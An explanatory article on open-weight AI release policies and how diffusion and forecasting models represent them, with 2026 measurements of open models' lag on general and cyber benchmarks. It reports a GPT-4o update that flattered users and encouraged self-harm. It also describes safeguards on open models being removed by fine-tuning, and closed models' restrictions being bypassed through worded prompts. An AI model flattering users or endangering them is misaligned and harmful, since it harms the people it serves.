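# Open-weight release policies in models of AI capability diffusion

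## What is an open-weight release, and why does it matter for how AI spreads?

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. With many of the best-known AI services, the company instead keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send it requests. The choice between these arrangements affects diffusion, the spread of a capability from the first actor that has it to others. A company decides who can use a capability it offers as a service, but once the weights are public, the capability can reach anyone with suitable hardware, including rival developers and criminals, and nobody can take the weights back.

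Researchers have tried to represent that choice in formal models. A formal model is a set of equations about developers, governments and users, not the AI model being released.

### Weights, open source and controlled access

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, and its weights are the numbers that determine the output. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, explained in a 2024 report that developers set these numbers by training the model on many examples. Training is the expensive part. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. The trained weights are stored as a file. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each, less than an ordinary hard drive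 holds.

Someone with the file can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on examples they choose. This takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch.

People often call such releases "open source", but few of them qualify. The Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for open-source licences, requires in its Open Source AI Definition that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the full training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most developers publish the weights and keep the rest. Withholding the code and data information matters a good deal to scientists who want to reproduce the training, but much less for diffusion, because the weights alone are enough to run and change the model.

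Under controlled access, people use a model through a website or an API (an interface that lets one program call another) and receive only its output. The provider can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce its rules and withdraw the model, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. This control is imperfect because users can bypass closed models' restrictions with cleverly worded prompts, and thieves may try to steal the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

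A capability can also spread through a model's outputs. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs so that it acquires part of the other's ability. A rival can do this to a closed model without access to its weights. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier, meaning the most capable US models at a given date. He has a stake in the issue because rivals distil the models of companies like his.

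A substitute is another route to an adequate version of a capability that somebody has withheld. Examples include a distilled model, a competitor's release, a theft or a successful independent effort. These routes remain open even when a developer closes one by keeping its weights private.

### Steps between closed and open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options for releasing a model into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The table below uses the seven-level version from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The examples also come from that report, except for GPT-J, which comes from Solaiman.

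| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API access | Send it requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access to fine-tuning | Adapt it through the provider's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify it | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
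| Weights, data and code, with restrictions on use | Study and rerun the training as well | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, for any purpose | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

The big step for diffusion is from fine-tuning through an API to downloadable weights. Until the weights can be downloaded, the provider can enforce its own rules. After that, it can forbid a use in the licence but can hardly prevent it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, give the example of Meta's models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used although the licence prohibited it.

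A developer can also move along the gradient over time. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, and studied possible harms between releases. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, offering it first as a hosted service, but Solaiman reports that someone leaked the weights 12 days later. A release policy can therefore specify whether, when and in what order to release versions of a model, though a leak can disrupt the schedule.

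### What a developer gives up

A developer that releases a model's weights first loses the ability to reverse the decision. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues point out that it could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million monthly downloads. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which puts off casual users, but a determined person will find another copy. The French company Mistral published one model, Mixtral 8x7b, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. A developer can also publish a corrected version of a model, but people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

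*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, stresses that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are released. The danger or advantage a released model carries can still shrink, even if every copy survives, because the model stays the same while frontier models improve and defences change.

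The developer also cannot see how people use the model, so it cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a harmful act to an account. Filters that block dangerous requests usually run alongside the model as separate software, and anyone who runs the model can switch them off. Fine-tuning removes the safeguards built into the model, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified to remove them. The lack of oversight attracts many users. A hospital, for example, can run an open model without sending patient data to anyone. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, noted in July 2026 that this kind of private hosting brings real benefits but rules out many of the ways providers catch misuse.

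If nobody can observe who runs an open model and for what, researchers will find it hard to measure the quantities they need for a formal model of diffusion. NTIA also noted that evidence that would justify restricting a model may appear only after its release, when restriction no longer works.

The third property is that weights are nearly free to copy, although a large model is expensive to run. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B in compressed form needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $25,000 each, or around $200,000 in total. At full precision and with long inputs, it needs twelve, or about $300,000. These early-2025 prices exclude servers and electricity. Most users would rent the hardware by the hour instead, and small models run on a personal computer.

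A sum of $300,000 is very little compared with a training bill in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It is still a lot for a lone criminal, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The computing power needed also depends on the amount of use. Someone who wants one dangerous answer needs a few hours on rented machines, whereas a company serving millions of customers needs a data centre. Release transfers a capability without the computing power to use it at scale, so a formal model that treats everyone who has the weights as equally able will overstate how far the capability has spread.

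### Two opposing claims

Many critics of open-weight release argue that it arms attackers. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set out an early and full version of this view in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They grant that publishing the code of ordinary software has helped defenders more than attackers, but they expect highly capable AI to differ. Attackers can strip out safeguards and train in new abilities, while defenders face flaws that are slow to study and seldom have a simple fix. Even a good fix may never reach the copies already in use. They accept that a model too risky to publish today may become safe to publish once society is better prepared.

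Critics add that release speeds up rivals, who can build on the published model instead of paying to train their own. Supporters of openness call this a benefit because it lets newcomers compete. Which view one takes depends on whether one wants the leader to stay ahead.

Supporters of open release counter that withholding weights mainly delays defenders and concentrates power. By early August 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but argue that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to them. They also warn that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. Their case is strongest where capable attackers can find a substitute,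 because withholding a model then delays them little, while lawful users have to wait.

US officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models when Amodei replied to the letter. He agreed with much of it and opposed such a ban, but he rejected the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He gave biology as a counterexample, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while protecting a population against it takes years.

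The disagreement is therefore largely about how soon an attacker would get a substitute, how much faster defenders work with the model, and how long their work takes. NTIA framed the comparison in terms of marginal risk, the harm that open weights add beyond what closed models and other technologies already make possible. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) puts the best open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, so the added harm from one release may be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a series of small increases can still add up to a large one.

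### The vocabulary of games and rates

Formal models represent these questions as variables. The analyst sets an exogenous variable from outside, for instance by assuming that open models follow closed ones after twelve months. An endogenous variable results from the choices that actors make inside the formal model. If the twelve-month lag is exogenous, adding a ban on open releases to the formal model leaves the lag unchanged, however much a real ban might change developers' behaviour.

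Developers often decide whether to publish their model weights during a race, in which several of them try to reach a capability first and the reward depends on who gets there when. Because each developer's best choice can depend on what the others do, analysts look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each earn 3 if both keep their weights private and 2 if both publish them. If only one publishes, it earns 4 by drawing users to its model, and the other earns 1. Each developer then earns more by publishing, whether the other keeps its weights private (4 instead of 3) or publishes them (2 instead of 1). The only equilibrium is for both to publish, although both would earn more if neither did. Different payoffs could produce a different equilibrium, so the result is only as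 credible as the payoffs assumed.

Payoffs also arrive at different times, so discounting reduces the value of later ones to make them comparable. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $100 a year from now counts as about $91 today, and at 50% it counts as about $67. If a release brings users at once and strengthens a competitor later, a developer with a high discount rate will find it more attractive than a developer with a low one.

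Nobody knows exactly when a substitute will turn up, so analysts often assume a constant rate per year. A rate of 2 a year means that the event would happen twice a year on average if it could recur, so the average wait for the first occurrence is six months. (The rate can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. The chance on any single day is about 2 in 365.) The share of actors still waiting after t years is e^(−2t). Of 1,000 actors without the capability, about 368 would still lack it after six months and about 135 after a year. Half would have it after little more than four months, which is shorter than the average wait because a few actors wait very long.

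Rates for independent routes add up. If rivals' releases supply a substitute at a rate of 1.5 a year and theft does at 0.5, the combined rate is 2 a year, which means an average wait of six months for the first substitute. The chance of finding a substitute probably rises with time, because techniques spread and hardware gets cheaper. A model with constant rates leaves this out, so an actor who has already waited a year without finding one still expects to wait another six months.

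## How does a release decision enter a model of AI progress?

A capability spreads even if no developer publishes the weights of a model that has it, because training gets cheaper. A company that cannot afford to train a model today can often afford it a few years later. This slower spread is the baseline for judging a release, which gives people the capability sooner than they could have trained such a model themselves.

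### Diffusion without a release

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the slow route with a few equations. An actor spends i dollars on training compute, the computing power that goes into training a model. Hardware turns the dollars into a number of operations, b = f_h(i), and algorithms turn the operations into a level of performance, p = f_a(b). Combining the two gives the performance that a sum of money buys:

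p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

Hardware and algorithms both improve, so f_c(i) rises over time for every budget i. This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year for all actors, including the richest.

Performance here means a direct measurement, such as a model's error on test data. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as write working code. Pilz and colleagues assume that a capability appears once performance passes a threshold. In their example, a large investor crosses the threshold first, followed by a company with a moderate budget and then an individual. By the time the capability has diffused to the individual, the large investor has moved far beyond the threshold.

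The paper's figures imply that training costs fell by a factor of roughly 3.6 a year, although it doesn't state a single rate. This estimate combines the performance per dollar of AI processors, which doubled about every two years, with improvements in image-recognition algorithms, which halved the necessary compute every nine months. Two direct comparisons give similar rates. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of about 3.8 a year. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for a tenth of the price, which implies a factor of about 3.2 a year.

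Suppose, then, that a capability first costs $100 million to train, which is the upper figure reported for GPT-4, and that the cost falls threefold a year. It costs $33 million after one year, $11 million after two and $1.2 million after four. An actor with $1 million waits about 4.2 years. If C is the initial cost, B the actor's budget and g the factor by which costs fall each year, the general formula is

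wait = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

At sixfold a year, the same actor waits about 2.6 years. An actor with $10 million waits 2.1 years at threefold and 1.3 years at sixfold. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the factor, doubling the factor from three to six shortens the wait by less than half.

The formula rests on simplifying assumptions that Pilz and colleagues relax later in the paper, including that everybody benefits equally from better algorithms. But OpenAI, which described the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019, published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. An outsider who got cheaper hardware but none of the better algorithms would see costs fall only 1.4-fold a year, and would wait about 13 years instead of 4.2. The wait therefore depends heavily on secrecy, although this case is extreme because ideas leak and other researchers rediscover them.

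Another assumption is that budgets stay constant, but the largest developers had been doubling their spending on training compute about every two years. If they continue, the capability they first reach two years from now will cost $200 million, and someone who still has $1 million will wait 4.8 years for it. The gap between the leader and everyone else then widens, even though each capability keeps getting cheaper.

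The wait or the lead can be shorter in two cases. First, some specialised models take little compute to train, even when they are new. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, so small actors might be able to train a dangerous tool of that kind from the start. Second, where performance reaches a ceiling, the leader can't improve any further and the others catch up. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better program.

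Release comes in only after all this. In the equations, actors have only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then drop that assumption and discuss published weights, APIs and theft in words, without adding them to the mathematics. The addition would be simple. The performance available to an actor is the larger of two numbers, what the actor can train and what the best published model offers:

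available performance = max(f_c(i), p_published)

A release raises the second number for everyone at once. The actor with $1 million no longer has to wait 4.2 years for training costs to fall. It waits until the developer publishes the model and then, as AISI notes, pays only for the compute to run it.

The cost of running a model at a given level of performance also falls. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. Someone with a good home computer therefore waits a year or less for performance that an organisation with $1 million would have to wait several years to train itself. The comparison is loose, because a small model can match a large one on tests without matching it at everything. Even so, small actors seem to gain most of their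 AI capabilities through published weights, so a model of diffusion that omits those weights will predict the spread years too late.

### What the forecasting models contain

The best-known forecasts of AI progress mostly estimate when a capability will first exist, rather than how it spreads. The owner of the first system can be the only actor that matters for such an estimate.

The December 2025 version of the *AI Futures Model*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts the dates of milestones such as the Automated Coder (an AI that fully automates coding) and superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). It doesn't predict who besides its developer could use such a system, or how soon. A model built to predict such dates doesn't need a release variable, though it could include one.

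METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, built a simplified version of the model and found the original's conclusions fairly robust to the simplification. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the two key uncertainties are how to measure algorithmic progress and how much real work is automated by a given amount of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Neither concerns access to models, so leaving out release may barely distort a forecast of when the capability first appears, provided that publishing weights doesn't itself change how fast the frontier advances. The omission matters more if a reader uses the same forecast to estimate when criminals, small companies or other countries will have the capability.

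Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which simulates the effect of AI automation on the whole economy, does not include release decisions. It has three linked parts, in which investment produces effective compute, compute automates tasks, and automation raises output, some of which goes back into AI. A single imaginary social planner makes every investment decision to maximise the value of consumption over time, so there are no competing developers to withhold weights from. Epoch chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about the structure of AI markets and left such structures to later work.

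The closest thing to a release decision in *GATE* is an optional setting for spillovers from research. It makes the model's planner undervalue research, as a company might if others benefited from its discoveries. Users could use the setting to imitate a world in which publication discourages investment, but they would have to choose the size of the effect themselves, and the model doesn't represent the transfer of weights. Epoch AI also cautions that *GATE* is better for general patterns than for its numbers, which it calls substantially more uncertain and unreliable.

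Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* has a similar gap. It follows Tom Davidson's earlier work on AI takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own development. Software progress in the model depends on cognitive labour and compute for experiments. Compute stays constant, while cognitive labour grows in proportion to the level of software because the AI does the research. This creates a feedback loop in which better software produces still better software. The loop has only one level of software, with no second developer working from an older or borrowed version. Representing a release would take at least two loops, with the follower's cognitive labour depending on the better of its own software and whatever the leader has published.

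*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario with several developers, informed by forecasts and war games. It follows a fictional US company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind it. Its main Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. Open weights appear as a single event in early 2026, when several publicly released models, one of them open-weight, match or exceed Agent-0, OpenBrain's public model from late 2025. OpenBrain responds by launching its next model, Agent-1.

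In AI 2027, companies launch models in response to competition, but until the story splits into two endings, nobody's reasons for publishing or withholding weights affect the plot. The important transfer of weights is a theft in February 2027, when Chinese spies steal Agent-2 and DeepCent puts it to work on AI research. Earlier in the story, AI 2027 estimates that stealing Agent-1 would speed up China's research by nearly 50%. A public release of Agent-1 would presumably have done as much for any developer with similar computing power, so the scenario contains the number needed to model a release but never uses it for that.

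Andrew Dickson objects to this omission at length in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" ...* (2025). He argues that such scenarios give one or two companies and governments control of nearly all the world's important AI, although strong open models already exist and several developers have promised more. He overstates slightly when he writes that open models don't appear in *AI 2027* at all. Dickson assumes that open-weight models lag the frontier by one year and applies that lag to the scenario's events. In February 2028 of the scenario, a frontier system can plan the creation of a mirror-life organism, a synthetic form of life that might destroy the biosphere. With a one-year lag, almost anybody could have that help by February 2029. Dickson asks why the scenario doesn't mention this capability a year after it terrifies everyone.

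Kokotajlo replied that some minor developer might release an equivalent of the February 2027 model in 2028, but that by then superintelligent systems would be working throughout the economy and the military. They would probably find a terrorist group before it finished a weapon, or limit the damage if it succeeded. He was not confident of this. He was more definite that, in the years up to 2027, open models would not be good enough to build a dangerous virus by themselves, and he knew of few groups that wanted one. He said he would worry much more if somebody showed him, for example, ten groups with the motive but not the expertise.

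Both sides accept a lag of around a year for the sake of argument, but they disagree about whether a dangerous capability stays dangerous once frontier models have improved. Pilz and colleagues had already expected large developers to use their better models for defence, for instance to find software flaws before weaker models could exploit them. They also warned that this may fail in biology, where even a much better model might not find a cure in time. Kokotajlo's reply holds only if the leader is far ahead, willing to deploy its systems for defence, and able to defend against that particular threat. The first condition follows from the fast takeoff in *AI 2027*, but the other two need separate arguments.

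The discussion under Dickson's essay also covered cheap improvements to models that are already public. One commenter cited DeepScaleR, a small model fine-tuned for about $4,500 that became competitive with frontier models on high-school mathematics but remained poor at everything else. In Pilz and colleagues' terms, a published model gives everyone a new starting point, so a small budget buys progress from there instead of from zero. Even the two-number formula above therefore understates the effect a release can have.

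### Five forms of the decision

Models that include release represent it in different ways. Dickson's is the simplest and treats release as a lag that the analyst chooses. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) treats it as an action that each developer takes during a race. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares release policies for an AI model that already exists, and describes a game by Landolt and colleagues in which players choose when to release. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats complete openness as an ideal case.

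| Form | How it looks in the model | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag | Open models reach each level a set time after closed ones | The analyst | Dickson's one-year lag |
| Yes-or-no or graded action | 0 for closed and 1 for open, or any value between them | Each developer | Mladenovic and colleagues, on when openness pays in a race |
| Date | The time at which the weights become public | A firm | Landolt and colleagues, a release-timing game in which defenders get the model first |
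| Menu | A short list of policies, ranked by their effect on society | A social planner | Commey, on four policies from controlled access to minimally restricted weights |
| Full sharing | Every developer's findings reach all the others at once | The analyst, as a limiting case | Gan, on a race in which nobody can get ahead |

A fixed lag is easy to add to any forecast, and it is enough for Dickson, who asks what the world looks like if open models keep following. But because the lag is assumed, Dickson's model cannot show why open models follow or whether a ban would stop them.

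Modeling a release decision as an action in a game lets developers respond to each other, but it captures little about timing. In the yes-or-no version of the game by Mladenovic and colleagues, a developer is either open or closed. In the graded version, it can choose a degree of openness such as 0.3 or 0.8, which multiplies both what it gains from outside contributors and what its rivals gain from its work. A value of 0.5 therefore brings half of each gain. Real release options come in distinct steps, so anyone using the result has to decide whether 0.5 means weights without the training code, a smaller version of the model, or something else.

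Unlike either of these forms, a release date can represent the fact that a developer may keep a model private while it is valuable and publish it later. The date can be the whole decision or one part of a larger choice. It is one part in Commey's set of four policies, one of which gives selected defenders access first and publishes the weights after a set period. The other three are controlled access, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions.

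The planner who chooses from Commey's menu of policies weighs benefits and harms to everyone, whereas a company would weigh its own profit and whatever share of the harm it had to bear. A government can use the planner's ranking to decide which policy it wants, but the ranking doesn't predict which policy a company will choose, and a company could make a harmful release that the planner would reject.

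In Gan's model, full sharing means that every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, so all of them work from one shared frontier. This goes further than publishing weights, because a developer that publishes only weights can keep its training methods private and begin the next model with an advantage. Gan notes that practice also departs from this ideal in other ways, since releases come late, some research stays private, and foreign competitors read what domestic developers publish. His result for full sharing is therefore a benchmark for how far openness could change a race, rather than a forecast for the next open-weight release.

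The forms also differ in when the decision is made. In the game by Mladenovic and colleagues, developers choose openness during the race, so the choice affects who wins. Commey starts with a finished model and studies what happens to it afterwards. A release can be good on one of these questions and bad on the other, for example if it protects software users but helps a careless developer catch up.

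### Constant lag or constant gap

When progress is steady, it makes little difference whether a modeller fixes the gap between open and closed models in months or in capability. When progress accelerates, a fixed lag in months means a growing gap in capability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score for each model. If the best closed models gain 15 points a year, a four-month lag equals a 5-point gap. If progress tripled to 45 points a year, a four-month lag would equal a 15-point gap.

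| Assumption | At 15 points a year | At 45 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| The lag stays at four months | Open models are 5 points behind | Open models are 15 points behind |
| The gap stays at 5 points | Open models are four months behind | Open models are about 40 days behind |

Both rows are based on the same facts. If AI progress becomes three times as fast, a constant time lag leaves open models three times as far behind in capability, while a constant capability gap means they arrive in a third of the time.

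Actual measurements don't convert this neatly. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026 and an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 15 points a year, the frontier would take more than six months to gain 8 points. Perhaps it moved faster than that during this period. It also jumps whenever a company launches a new model, and those jumps can affect the average lag and the average gap differently. A modeller should therefore say which of the two numbers they fitted the model to, and not derive one from the other.

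Gan's takeoff model shows how far a constant lag can stretch. He measures capability on a scale from 0, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his illustrative calibration a developer at full speed covers the distance in 18 months. Research speeds up for two reasons. The available research capacity doubles every year, and an AI at the top of the scale makes research ten times as productive as one at the bottom. Solving his equations for these numbers gives capability after t months as approximately

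F(t) = −log₁₀(1 − 0.492 × (2^(t/12) − 1))

The developer reaches the halfway mark after about 15 months and covers the second half in the last three. A follower that always trails by three months, which is not part of Gan's own analysis, would be about 0.06 behind on the scale after six months, 0.12 after twelve and 0.20 after fifteen. When the leader finishes in month 18, the follower would have only just reached the halfway mark, even though it is still three months behind. If it had instead kept a constant gap of 0.06 on the scale, it would have finished within days of the leader.

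In *AI 2027*, the Chinese company DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain shrinks in calendar time while the capability gap grows. DeepCent is six months behind in mid-2026, when AI assistance makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The scenario attributes roughly half of ordinary progress to algorithms and half to more compute, so OpenBrain's overall progress is about 1.25 times as fast, and the six-month lag equals about seven and a half months of progress at the ordinary pace. By August 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind. But OpenBrain's overall progress has reached about five times the ordinary pace by June and is still speeding up, so the two-month lag equals at least ten months of progress at the ordinary pace.

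Whether a model should assume a steady time lag or a steady capability gap depends on why open models trail. If their developers mainly need a certain number of months to copy an idea, collect data and complete a training run, and AI does not shorten that work, the lag should stay roughly constant. If AI speeds up their work as much as it speeds up the leader's, the lag shrinks and the capability gap is likely to be the steadier of the two.

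A third possibility is that only the leader accelerates, because it keeps its best research systems to itself. Suppose the closed frontier jumps to 45 points a year while open models continue at 15, starting 5 points behind. After one year they are 35 points behind and their lag has grown from four months to more than nine, so neither the gap in points nor the lag in months stays constant. We would expect roughly this from Forethought's feedback loop if each developer could use only its own software. Publishing a strong research model would then help followers more than the same release does today.

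Whether a model holds the time lag or the capability gap constant also determines what its forecast implies for safety. A commenter on Dickson's essay argued that a one-year lag means "irrelevance" during an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI self-improvement. Dickson asked for evidence and was told that it depends on the speed of takeoff. The claim is reasonable if the lag stays at a year and defenders can use the better models. It fails if the capability gap stays constant, because open models then never fall far behind. Defenders also have less time in that case. With a 5-point gap, tripling the rate of progress shortens the time between the first closed model with a dangerous capability and the first open one from four months to about 40 days.

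A developer's release policy can fix either the lag between a model's launch and the release of its weights or, roughly, the capability gap between its open models and its best one. If the developer publishes every model twelve months after launch, the lag is fixed, and its open models become less competitive as progress accelerates. If it always publishes the model two generations behind its best, the gap stays roughly constant, but the lag depends on how often it launches a new generation. With a new generation every six months, the weights come out a year after launch. With one every two months, they come out after four months, before a six-month safety study could be finished.

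## How far behind the frontier are open weights?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. A forecast that uses one of these figures also depends on how the lag was measured, because different methods can produce estimates that differ by a factor of two for the same open model.

### How analysts compute a lag

One way to measure an open model's lag is to find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well on the same test, then take the time between the two release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method with the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

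The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Nobody could measure in June how long open developers would take to match it. If closed models have just made a large jump, open developers may take longer to catch up than they did before.

Edwards and Emberson used a more elaborate version of the method for Epoch AI's capabilities index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the open model with the highest score so far and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Scores on the index are uncertain, so they re-estimated them many times from random resamples of the test results. They counted a closed model as significantly better if the open model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months, or six when they required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed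 model's.

The choice of rule makes a large difference to the measured lag of Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026. Epoch AI gives it a score of 151.6, above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. By estimated score, it was at least five months behind at release. But the margin of error is several points wide, so under the lenient rule Kimi K2.6 can count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or even later models, which shortens its measured lag.

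The stricter rule also removes most of the mismatch between the four-month lag and the 8-point gap in the index. At 15 points a year, six months of progress is 7.5 points, which is within Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the gap (7 to 11). Six months is therefore probably the better choice for a modeller who needs a lag that fits the capability gap.

Averaging the lag over all days gives a slightly longer figure than measuring it only on release days, because an open model falls another day behind each day until a better one replaces it.

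In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months since January 2023, with a gap of about 7 points. The increase to four months is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one covers only five months, a period short enough for one or two releases to change the result.

### The lag on cyber tasks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures the gap in one dangerous skill, hacking. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The easiest suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) in each. GLM-5.2 did about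 as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, so the lag of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this range was longer than seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was itself behind the cyber frontier.

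AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. A model can also stall because it loses track of a long task, even if it has the skill for the next step. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI's internal evaluations had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag on cyber tasks therefore seems to have shortened, while the general lag measured by Epoch AI hardly changed. AISI warns against extrapolating this trend. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and the open models it tested had caught up only with models released before those two.

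Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, was an early test of whether open developers could follow. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated it together, and CAISI (2026) published the results in July and updated them in August. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They gained full control of the target program in about half of the tasks, while K3 did so in none.

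CAISI calls these scores preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months. K3 clearly improved on the earlier open models, but it had not matched the jump that closed models made in the spring.

### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Test | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Capabilities index | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities index | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
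| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Open models in 2026 | About 7 months |

GLM-5.2 has three different lags in the table, so much of the disagreement comes from the tests. Kimi K3's standing varies even more from test to test. The analyst firm RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* describes it as comparable on the Intelligence Index to GPT-5.5, which was less than three months older. On the Vals Index, another combined test, K3 came tenth. Moonshot AI's own description of the model, *Kimi K3*, reports that it beats the leading US models at finding information on the web. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, it trails Claude Fable 5 by about ten points without tools, but OpenAI's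 GPT-5.6 Sol by only one. Developers' tables need some caution. Moonshot used its own software to run K3 on several coding tests. On one long coding test that K3 won, Claude Fable 5's service fell back from the full model on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered Fable's score.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known public tests, which makes it look better than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with tests whose questions are kept private, and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch AI's four-month lag would give a lag of nearly eight months, although the factor comes from other data. Private tests can exaggerate the gap, because testers often keep the questions secret by running Chinese open models through other hosting companies, where a poor installation can lower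 the score.

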